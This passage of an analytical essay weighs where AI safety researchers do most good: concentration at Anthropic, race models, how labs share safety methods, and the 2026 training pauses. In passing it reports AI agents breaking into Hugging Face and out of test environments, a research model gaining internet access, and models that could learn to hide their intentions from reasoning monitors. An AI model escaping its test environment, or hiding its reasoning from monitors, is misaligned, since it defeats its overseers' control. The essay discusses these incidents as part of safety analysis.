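| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2026, to May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.9 |

Anthropic wrote almost half of the papers in 2025 but only a third in the first five months of 2026. Authorship was most concentrated in 2023, when DeepMind wrote 13 of the 22 papers. These numbers are small, and the institute's staff took over the list from another compiler in mid-2025, so the latest change may partly reflect different judgements about what to include. Still, they don't show a steady shift towards Anthropic. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral published none of the listed papers.

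Many safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In an online argument, one participant said that Anthropic employed more than half of the movement's safety talent, weighted by ability, and later put the share at around 55%. This person had made spreadsheets over several years but gave no breakdown. Someone else doubted the figure, especially if it included non-technical staff.

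Anthropic's 40 people are only 7% of McAleese's total. Even if the company had 200, its share would be 26%. But his list includes many university groups whose members may have no connection to effective altruism, so the 55% figure could be roughly right for that community and far too high for the whole field.

### The case for choosing DeepMind over Anthropic

In late 2024 Mark Xu, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, suggested that too many of his peers were choosing Anthropic. Several premises of his short forum post, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, can be checked separately.

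Xu thought DeepMind might build the most capable models, because it had many talented people and Google owned a lot of computers. Anthropic rented its computing power, and a supplier such as Amazon might stop renting it out to build its own models. If DeepMind did build the most capable models, safety researchers would want a strong team there, because those systems would be the most dangerous. This premise looks weaker now that Google's models have fallen behind and Anthropic has committed so much money to computing power, but Google led the rankings as recently as 2025 and could lead them again.

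He also argued that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place for a safety researcher to work. Because people would choose it partly for their own comfort, more of them would go there than would be best for everyone else. Economists would call the extra risk to everyone else an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. The argument applies even if Anthropic is a good choice, as long as some researchers who would be slightly happier there would be more useful at DeepMind.

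Habit could have the same effect. Xu had heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. DeepMind had only recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who had picked Anthropic for its location now had an alternative. Alex Turner, one of the team members Xu named, has since resigned.

Xu conceded that a researcher at DeepMind would face more politics and bureaucracy, and might get less done. He thought this mattered most if a researcher's value came mainly from the research itself, which he considered possible but not very plausible. So his case depends largely on what a safety team does for its lab.

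The replies focused on that point. One commenter thought research productivity probably mattered most, because strong researchers in one place learn from one another and give better feedback, so the benefits could compound. The commenter guessed that Anthropic also gave its safety teams more computing power per person, and added that DeepMind might be the worse choice even for someone who mainly wanted influence, because a larger and more bureaucratic organisation is harder to change.

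Another commenter had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture at Anthropic and DeepMind. They thought Anthropic's safety culture was still not good enough but could perhaps be improved, whereas DeepMind's was beyond repair. They said the aim should be to create "the one actually good scaling lab", but found it hard to explain why having one would be so valuable.

A third pointed out that published alignment research is useful wherever someone does it. This weakens the objection to working at DeepMind but doesn't give anyone a reason to go there. If every lab can use the results, a researcher should work wherever the research goes best.

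People at DeepMind agreed with Xu and invited readers to apply. One commenter listed strengths that outsiders overlook, such as DeepMind's work on international coordination and the support of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a "CERN for AI", a shared international research centre. The commenter acknowledged that Google has ultimate control, so it's unclear how much the views of DeepMind's leaders count.

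### Joining a lab that is already crowded

Before joining Anthropic in 2025, Carlsmith took seriously the objection that too many safety researchers were concentrating there. He worried about groupthink, people becoming less willing to criticise the company, and unhealthy effects on who has status in the field. He also thought that some of the researchers there might be more useful elsewhere, and that the field was becoming too exposed to the failure of a single company.

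He saw some benefit in having more colleagues with a similar focus. Anthropic also seemed a notably better place for him to do his planned work on Claude's character. Otherwise, he said, he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration.

This reasoning can be right for one person and still lead to crowding when hundreds of people use it. A recruit to Anthropic gets better colleagues, but groupthink hurts the whole field, and a smaller safety team at another lab leaves everyone that lab might harm less protected. Few recruits will have as specific a reason for choosing Anthropic as Carlsmith did.

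Concentrating safety researchers at Anthropic also makes it harder to judge whether the company does more good than harm. When Carlsmith imagined the industry without Anthropic, he felt worse about it. But he warned that anyone doing this should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would be working on safety at DeepMind, OpenAI or a government institute, and the loss of their work there is one downside of Anthropic's success in hiring them.

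### Weakest links, best shots and O-rings

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section and floods the whole island, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful resident. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good. He contrasted it with a best-shot good, such as a ring of missile batteries defending a city against a single missile. Only one battery has to hit it, so the city's safety depends mostly on the best one.

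If a disaster at any lab would harm the whole world, preventing one is close to a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends mostly on the least safe lab. A new way of detecting deception in a model is closer to a best-shot good, because other labs can copy the best version. Researchers who invent methods might therefore do more good together, while those who apply them need to be at every lab that could cause a disaster.

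The weakest-link argument would send researchers to xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek rather than DeepMind, which isn't the weakest link. Hardly any safety researcher recommends joining those three labs. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a newcomer there would have few safety colleagues and might have no say over releases. Even people who favour spreading out seem to accept that a researcher needs a lab that is willing to listen.

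According to one reply to Xu, the answer depends on whether safety within a lab is an "O-ring process" or a "Swiss-cheese process". Michael Kremer introduced the first idea to economics in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product is worth something only if every task goes well, so one careless worker can ruin the work of many careful ones. In the Swiss-cheese model, from accident research, each safeguard has holes, but an accident happens only if a hazard gets through every safeguard.

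Suppose each lab has two safeguards, and a researcher can raise the reliability of one from 50% to 90%. The other is 50% reliable at a careless lab and 90% reliable at a careful one.

| | Gain in safety at the careless lab | Gain in safety at the careful lab |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring: both safeguards must work | 20 points (25% to 45%) | 36 points (45% to 81%) |
| Swiss cheese: one working safeguard is enough | 20 points (75% to 95%) | 4 points (95% to 99%) |

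The researcher should join the careful lab if safety is an O-ring process and the careless one if it is a Swiss-cheese process. Real labs have elements of both. Training a model to refuse, screening its answers and monitoring its users are layers of protection, and each can catch failures that the others miss. But a chief executive who can approve a release against advice is a single point of failure. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Until OpenAI does so, adding researchers to the group may make little difference to the most important decisions.

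Kremer's model can also explain why someone might want one good lab. Suppose two labs each have two essential jobs, and a lab is safe only if both jobs are done safely. Of the four people who fill them, two do their job safely 90% of the time and the other two 50% of the time. If the careful pair work together, their lab has an 81% chance of being safe and the other lab has a 25% chance. If each lab gets one of them, both labs have a 45% chance. The chance that at least one lab is safe is 86% with the careful pair together and 70% with them apart, but the chance that both are safe is 20% either way.

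One careful lab is valuable if it can protect people from other labs' mistakes, for instance by showing those labs which safety measures work or by persuading governments to require them. It is much less valuable if a disaster at a careless lab would be irreversible.

### A worked example with three labs

Suppose three labs employ 30 equally good safety researchers in total, and their disaster risks are independent. A lab with no safety researchers has a 10% risk, and every ten researchers halve it, so a lab with *n* researchers has a risk of 10% × 2^(−*n*/10).

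With 10 researchers at each of the three labs, each lab has a 5% risk of disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If one lab has 24 researchers and the others have 3 each, the large team's lab has a risk of only 1.9%, but the other two have risks of 8.1% each, and the chance of at least one disaster rises to 17.2%. Moving one person from the large team to a small one would raise the risk at the larger team's lab by 0.14 percentage points and lower it at the smaller team's lab by 0.54.

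Now suppose each lab gets half the benefit of the others' work. In the even split, each lab has its own 10 researchers plus the equivalent of another 10, and the chance of a disaster falls to 7.3%. If the 24 researchers concentrated in one lab are also 1.5 times as productive because they work together, they do the work of 36. Their lab then benefits from the equivalent of 39 researchers, and each small lab from the equivalent of 22.5. This lowers the chance of a disaster to 4.8%, so concentration is now safer than the even split.

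| Assumption | Split 10/10/10 | Split 24/3/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs gain nothing from one another's work | 14.3% | 17.2% |
| Labs gain nothing from one another, but the large team is 1.5 times as productive | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Labs gain half the benefit of others' work | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Labs gain half, and the large team is 1.5 times as productive | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| As above, but teams of three can use only a quarter of others' work | 7.3% | 8.7% |

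These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, neither spillovers nor higher productivity would be enough alone to make concentration safer. If the large team is 1.5 times as productive, concentration is safer once labs gain a little over a tenth of the benefit of others' work. If they gain half, a productivity advantage of about 6% is enough.

The last row adds a complication, because a lab needs people who can understand a new method, adapt it to its own models and persuade colleagues to use it. If teams of three are too small to do this well, spreading out is safer again. A sensible compromise might be a large group at one lab and an adequate team at each of the others.

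The 24, 3 and 3 split is also far more extreme than most estimates of the real one. If the 30 researchers were divided in proportion to McAleese's headcounts for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, the risk without spillovers would be 14.7%, compared with 14.3% for an even split. On these assumptions, the choice between Anthropic and DeepMind matters much less than whether labs with almost no safety staff can get some.

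### Which methods other labs adopted

Labs have copied one another's safety methods most readily when the methods also improved their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. As Delaney, Guest and Williams explain in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. It became a standard part of training. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people now work on this and similar ways of adjusting a model's behavior.

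Research on control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers, is a better test because its commercial value is less obvious. Delaney and colleagues examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none on control. People outside the labs were developing the idea, particularly at Redwood Research, a nonprofit where McAleese counted ten staff. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed all three labs and the UK's AI Security Institute among those working on control.

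OpenAI has since adopted a version of it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a powerful model reviews the actions of the company's internal coding agents and alerts staff to any that seem to break company rules or go against a user's wishes. The labs might have done this without Redwood, because their staff had begun to rely on AI agents. But the case suggests that a small group can influence several labs without working at any of them.

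Written policies spread quickly too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, a little over two years after the first appeared. Governments helped by getting companies to promise a policy at the Seoul summit, so researchers and competitors were not the only cause. Stelling and colleagues gave these documents a wide range of scores, which shows that companies can copy the form of a policy without much of its substance.

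Labs also release tools that any other lab can use. Anthropic has published Petri, which automatically tests models for bad behavior, and software for tracing how a model reaches an answer. OpenAI has released tests of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. There is no public record of how many labs use these tools.

Some of the clearest cooperation concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had joined other researchers in warning developers not to train models on whether this reasoning looks good, because a model might learn to hide its intentions. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally trained some released models this way to a limited extent. It said it had corrected the training and found no clear evidence of harm. A shared rule like this is useful to every lab, but each lab needs people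 who can tell when it has broken the rule.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while two of OpenAI's general chat models were more willing to help with misuse. Arb Research lists the two reports among the labs' main safety publications of the year.

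OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models illustrate both sides of the argument over concentration. OpenAI got an outside opinion from a strong team at a competitor, which is a spillover. But it needed capable safety staff of its own to test Claude in return and to use Anthropic's findings. The tests also covered models that had already been released, so they came too late to influence the original release decisions. The two companies have also cooperated on training, through a joint group of mentors at MATS, a programme for new safety researchers.

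### What stays inside the labs

Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it would also make competitors' models more capable or help foreign governments. Staff may not want to spend time writing a paper. Companies probably have the most reason to withhold research on robustness, which includes defending models against people who try to trick them, because a published defence can help attackers get around it. Some of this research is also what rival labs most need.

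Competition may be reducing what AI labs share. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities and found some evidence that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. These figures cover all generative AI research, not just safety, but DeepMind's safety papers in the Future of Life Institute's list also fell, from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025.

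The safety research that the labs do publish is influential. Among the 1,178 safety and reliability papers that Strauss and colleagues examined, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities, even though the universities appeared on about twice as many papers as the companies did. Citations show that other researchers read a paper, but they don't show whether another lab changed how it trains or releases models.

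Only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. Studying these properly requires records of how people use the products, which outsiders can rarely see. If one company employs most of the field's researchers and they share its interests, gaps like this could persist because nobody elsewhere has the data or the time to fill them.

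Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, shows how one lab's preferences can shape a field. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found, which they thought might reflect the company's history and values more than commercial incentives. Other labs could benefit from a strong specialist team without building their own, but if the team's approach didn't work, much of the field's effort would have gone into the same mistake. Having separate teams makes a correction more likely. In 2025, for example, DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported disappointing results with one popular technique and gave it lower priority.

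It's therefore hard to say what share of a safety team's work reaches other labs. The share is probably well above a tenth for ideas that researchers can publish and others can easily test, but it may be close to zero for defences against attack, knowledge of a particular model, and arguments with managers about a release.

### Working for an evaluator or a government

Xu thought the choice between Anthropic and DeepMind mattered less than whether to join a lab or an outside organisation. Independent evaluators test several companies' models, and government institutes can also advise the people who write the rules. McAleese counted 100 technical staff across the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, slightly more than at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. His figures for the labs are low, which probably makes the outside groups look larger by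 comparison than they are.

In the worked example with an even split, a researcher at a lab contributes one unit of work there and half a unit at each of the other two, for a total of two units. An independent researcher would have to contribute two-thirds of a unit at each of the three labs to do as much good. That is plausible for someone who designs a test that every lab adopts, but less so for someone who is limited to the access the labs allow.

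Outside researchers still have limited access. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic offers deeper access to only a very small number of testing partners, and that OpenAI restricts it to trusted assessors. Independent researchers can apply to either company for credits to use its models, usually worth up to $1,000. METR now has employee-level access at Anthropic, but few other outsiders have comparable access. Companies that release their models' weights, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone study them closely, which makes outside research easier at some of the labs that do the least safety research themselves.

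The example leaves out the value of independence. Delaney and colleagues note that a lab has an incentive to design safety tests its models will pass. Paying an outside firm only partly solves this, since the firm may go easy on a client to keep its business. Delaney and colleagues therefore see a case for governments and charities to fund safety testing, no matter how much of it the labs do themselves.

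Some money already goes the other way, from labs to outside researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research. The Future of Life Institute also lists a DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, but it found no comparable programme at Meta or xAI. Such grants let a lab support research without adding to its own safety team, although researchers who depend on them may hesitate to criticise the donor.

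Working at a lab could also affect someone's later career. Xu warned that after an AI disaster the public might see former lab staff as corrupted, even those who had tried to prevent it, much as some environmentalists distrust people who worked for oil companies to reduce their emissions. A commenter replied that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all moved from labs to respected jobs in government or nonprofits. Xu answered that he was worried about future attitudes. For now, lab experience seems to help people who want to evaluate labs.

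Whether safety researchers do more good together or spread out may depend on what they work on. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues named three neglected areas that they thought companies had little incentive to pursue. One was building model organisms, AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem. Labs have since taken this up, and both Anthropic's fellowship and its joint mentoring with OpenAI now offer it. The prediction may have failed because it left out the values of the companies' own staff. The other two areas were the risks from many AI systems interacting and designing systems to be safe from the start. Neither is among the topics that the Future of Life Institute lists for the labs' mentoring programmes, so a researcher who specialises in one of them may do more good at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute.

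## Whether a safety-minded leader slows or speeds the other labs

A lab whose safety record attracts researchers also gets better at building powerful models. Andrej Karpathy and John Jumper, who both joined Anthropic in 2026, are best known for making AI more capable. If they had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind instead, the industry would have had the same amount of talent, but Anthropic would have been a weaker competitor. Anthropic's leaders expect the other labs to respond to its strength by becoming more careful, while critics expect them to go faster.

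### The race to the top

Dario Amodei calls the hopeful version a "race to the top". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) explains how it should work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices if those practices attract the best recruits. Anthropic's public analyses of risk also help society oversee the whole industry.

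Amodei gives the most detail about hiring. Many recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. If he is right, one lab's safety pledges can improve even the labs that lose recruits because of those pledges. But he does not name a practice or a company, and as Anthropic's chief executive he is likely to remember the successes better than the failures.

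Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but sees how it could mislead. Candidates know that Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so they may credit a safety practice when they really came for the pay or the models. The other company then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. This may do no harm at first, since a lab that improves its safety for a mistaken reason has still improved it. But the lab might lose interest if its hiring doesn't get easier.

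Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could set an example from second place, its lead mainly encourages others to race to superintelligence as well. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for that.

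### What the other labs copied

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of written safety frameworks. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta with its own in February 2025. OpenAI's is the most convincing case of imitation, because it came only three months after Anthropic's and before the Seoul pledge obliged anyone to publish one. But the British government had asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so OpenAI was also under government pressure.

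Other labs also copied the pause commitment, at least on paper. OpenAI's first framework ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards, and the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta also described conditions for stopping. The Future of Life Institute found that none of these commitments lasted in its original form. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles the exception in Anthropic's policy, so labs seem to copy one another's exceptions as readily as their commitments.

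Anthropic's practices have also given legislators a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which several were already doing voluntarily. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei has cited this exemption with approval, although Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how much it spares them. Anthropic's influence hasn't always made laws stricter. In 2024 it asked California to narrow SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill. It later concluded that the amended version would probably do more good than harm, but the governor vetoed the bill.

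A newer example is the employee-level access that Anthropic now gives outside evaluators. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since called for similar steps across the industry.

There is no well-documented case of a lab strengthening its framework to keep or win back staff. OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms in 2024 after several safety researchers had left, but a press investigation had also just exposed those terms. Another possible case is a September 2026 staff meeting where Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the meeting followed resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments. Fear of losing staff could have been one of Altman's reasons,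 but OpenAI had already interrupted training in August, three weeks before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, so the security incidents probably mattered more.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Each lab has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a lab down, so the lab with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A lab values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the lab minds someone else winning.

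Suppose the labs know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second lab must set its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's level, s, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity, so the second lab will stay behind only if s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader stays ahead only if its safety level is 0.2 or lower, and at 0.2 the chance of disaster is 80%.

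If the labs know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n labs chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest capability a lab could have and e is the enmity between labs. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, adding a fifth lab to a race of four raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more labs and more enmity can both increase the danger, and were surprised to find that better information about capabilities does too.

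The labs in the model all have the same preferences. To see what a more cautious lab would change, suppose the labs are 0.1 apart in capability and one of them insists on full safety.

| Lab that insists on full safety | Chance of disaster with two labs | Chance of disaster with three labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| The leader | 10% | 80% |
| The second lab | 0% | 60% |

In a race between two labs, a leader that insists on full safety will lose, but the other lab can win by being only slightly less careful, with a safety level just under 0.9. When a third lab is competing, the second must cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead of the third, so the leader's restraint achieves nothing. Anthropic makes essentially this argument against pausing alone.

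A careful lab in second place reduces the risk only because it doesn't put pressure on the leader, so the risk would be just as low if that lab didn't exist. If it races like the others, the chance of disaster with three labs rises from 60% to 80%. A defender of Anthropic could reply that the company's research lets every lab be safer with less loss of speed. In this example, the research would have to halve the speed the leader loses to safety just to offset the pressure a second lab adds by racing. The leader could then stay ahead with a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, which would bring the chance of disaster back to 60%.

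Real labs release one AI model after another rather than racing to a single finishing line, and they can respond to what the others do, which makes it easier to cooperate. A lab that is behind can also cause a disaster. The race model is most useful for showing that a careful lab's effect depends on how many others are close to it and on whether it competes as hard as they do.

### Arguments over Anthropic's existence

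People in the AI safety community have argued for years about whether Anthropic should exist. One critic on LessWrong wrote that its founders had done damage no later safety work could undo, first by quickly scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then by starting a competitor. The critic thought both decisions left less time to make AI safe.

An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 strongly disagreed, writing that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong and that they would otherwise have quit and spoken out years ago. The employee had written down in advance what would make them leave, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. After Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, another participant asked what could ever count as a violation if that didn't. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing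 the policy, so the employee could stay without contradicting their list, but a promise to resign over a policy means less if the company can rewrite the policy first.

An early investor in Anthropic wrote in the same discussion that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and that a world without that investment did not look obviously better. Someone else had declined to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans. In a separate discussion, a former employee thought it entirely plausible that Anthropic had done more harm than good, but said the same of almost any significant actor in AI.

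One commenter defended Anthropic by arguing that if people who worry about AI refuse to work on capabilities, the main effect is to leave the work to people who care less about the risks. Any slowdown in progress is a smaller, secondary effect. This holds if a lab can replace a worried researcher with someone just as capable, because it then loses a potential objector and hardly slows down. The harder the researcher is to replace, the more the refusal slows progress.

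*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that worried staff quit and found an even safer lab, overseen by a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss the chief executive. The post presents this as a radical idea that nobody has tried, although OpenAI had such a board and Anthropic began when worried staff left OpenAI. Its serious objection is that each new lab founded for safety also adds a competitor.

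Carlsmith weighed the same question before he joined Anthropic. He thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, because frontier labs can do some useful things that nobody else can and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He expected those benefits to outweigh its contribution to the race, but was less sure than he wanted to be. He also didn't treat the answer as decisive. He knew safety researchers at places he considered much more likely to be harmful, and still thought they were right to work there.

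Carlsmith also answered people who think restraining AI development should be the priority and is best done from outside the companies. He agreed that restraint was extremely important, but argued that a lab can promote it by sharing credible evidence of danger, supporting regulation or showing how to test for dangerous abilities. The lab's staff can help with all of these. He also wanted someone to work out how to make powerful AI safe, since a pause gives people time for that work.

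A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated the case for staying in the race by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if another lab does. On those numbers, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But the calculation leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects the other labs. If Anthropic has an even chance of building it first, staying in raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%. If the added competition also makes every lab less careful and lowers both figures by ten points, the overall chance falls back to 60%, the same as if Anthropic had stopped.

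### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He resigned in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Three months later, after hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, safety researchers and journalists, he explained why in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026).

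Zarkesh thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he worries that if staff think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify giving up a safety principle that might make it lose the lead. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would make a decision that risked falling behind.

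He sees this in how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first its leaders were unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. Later they aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually, he writes, the company saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites the loss of the pause commitment and a reversal over zero data retention, under which the company keeps no record of what business customers send to its models.

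Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians, and its efforts to raise public awareness of AI's risks. He also counts its embedded evaluators, its recent training delay and its transfer of capabilities researchers to safety as real sacrifices. But he finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify. He thinks it sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks it helped Chinese companies, which could train their models on Claude's answers.

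Zarkesh's most original argument is that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because Anthropic justifies being at the frontier largely by saying that nobody else can be trusted to lead. He believes this makes cooperation harder, and that he did not recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. The race model partly supports his concern. In the model, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between labs, so halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead.

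In his view, OpenAI has already made a gesture of trust. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Labs usually keep such figures private. Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

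Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch and was unhappy that Amodei's November essay gave it only one sentence. He also told former colleagues to talk more to people outside the company and hoped that Amodei and Altman would talk to each other, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

The letter is strongest on what Zarkesh saw firsthand, such as how colleagues justified decisions. He couldn't see as directly what drove OpenAI and Google, and he doesn't try to estimate how much slower they would have been without Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 while Anthropic was still holding Claude back, so Anthropic did not start the commercial race, though it may have affected the pace afterwards.

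Some of Anthropic's distrust is also based on experience. Its founders worked with Altman, and OpenAI's own directors later dismissed him for a lack of candour. Zarkesh accepts that there are historical reasons for the distrust. It has not prevented all cooperation, since the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. One test of Zarkesh's theory would be whether Anthropic publishes comparable figures. Anthropic would lose some secrecy, but it would not have to trust Altman's promises.

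### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, whose reputation for caution is weaker than Anthropic's, interrupted training first. It slowed down in August because, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

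These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race to the top, because OpenAI stopped in response to its own accidents rather than Anthropic's example. But the August pause came close to what an if-then commitment is supposed to achieve. If OpenAI wrote its framework partly because Anthropic had published one, Anthropic deserves some indirect credit. During the second pause, OpenAI went further and wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

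In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the security of its model weights and the new model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. That is about 2% of its employees but presumably a much larger share of its researchers.

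Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, modeled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they considered a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so its staff can begin the run in January with better methods.

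| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The forecasters assumed that each wait would apply the whole time AI is taking over AI research, so a short trial would achieve less. They welcomed the waiting periods but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown.

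A delay of two to three days is too short to make AI much safer by itself, but it may matter more as evidence that a leading lab can hold back and survive. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had gone public only on 19 November, after raising $81 billion. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. Other labs may conclude that investors will tolerate caution. For job-seekers, however, a delay that investors don't mind is weak evidence that a lab would accept a large loss for safety.

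A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought an insider would expose a fake pause. That is plausible at a company with so many safety-minded staff, but an employee would first have to know the original schedule.

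### Obstacles to a joint limit

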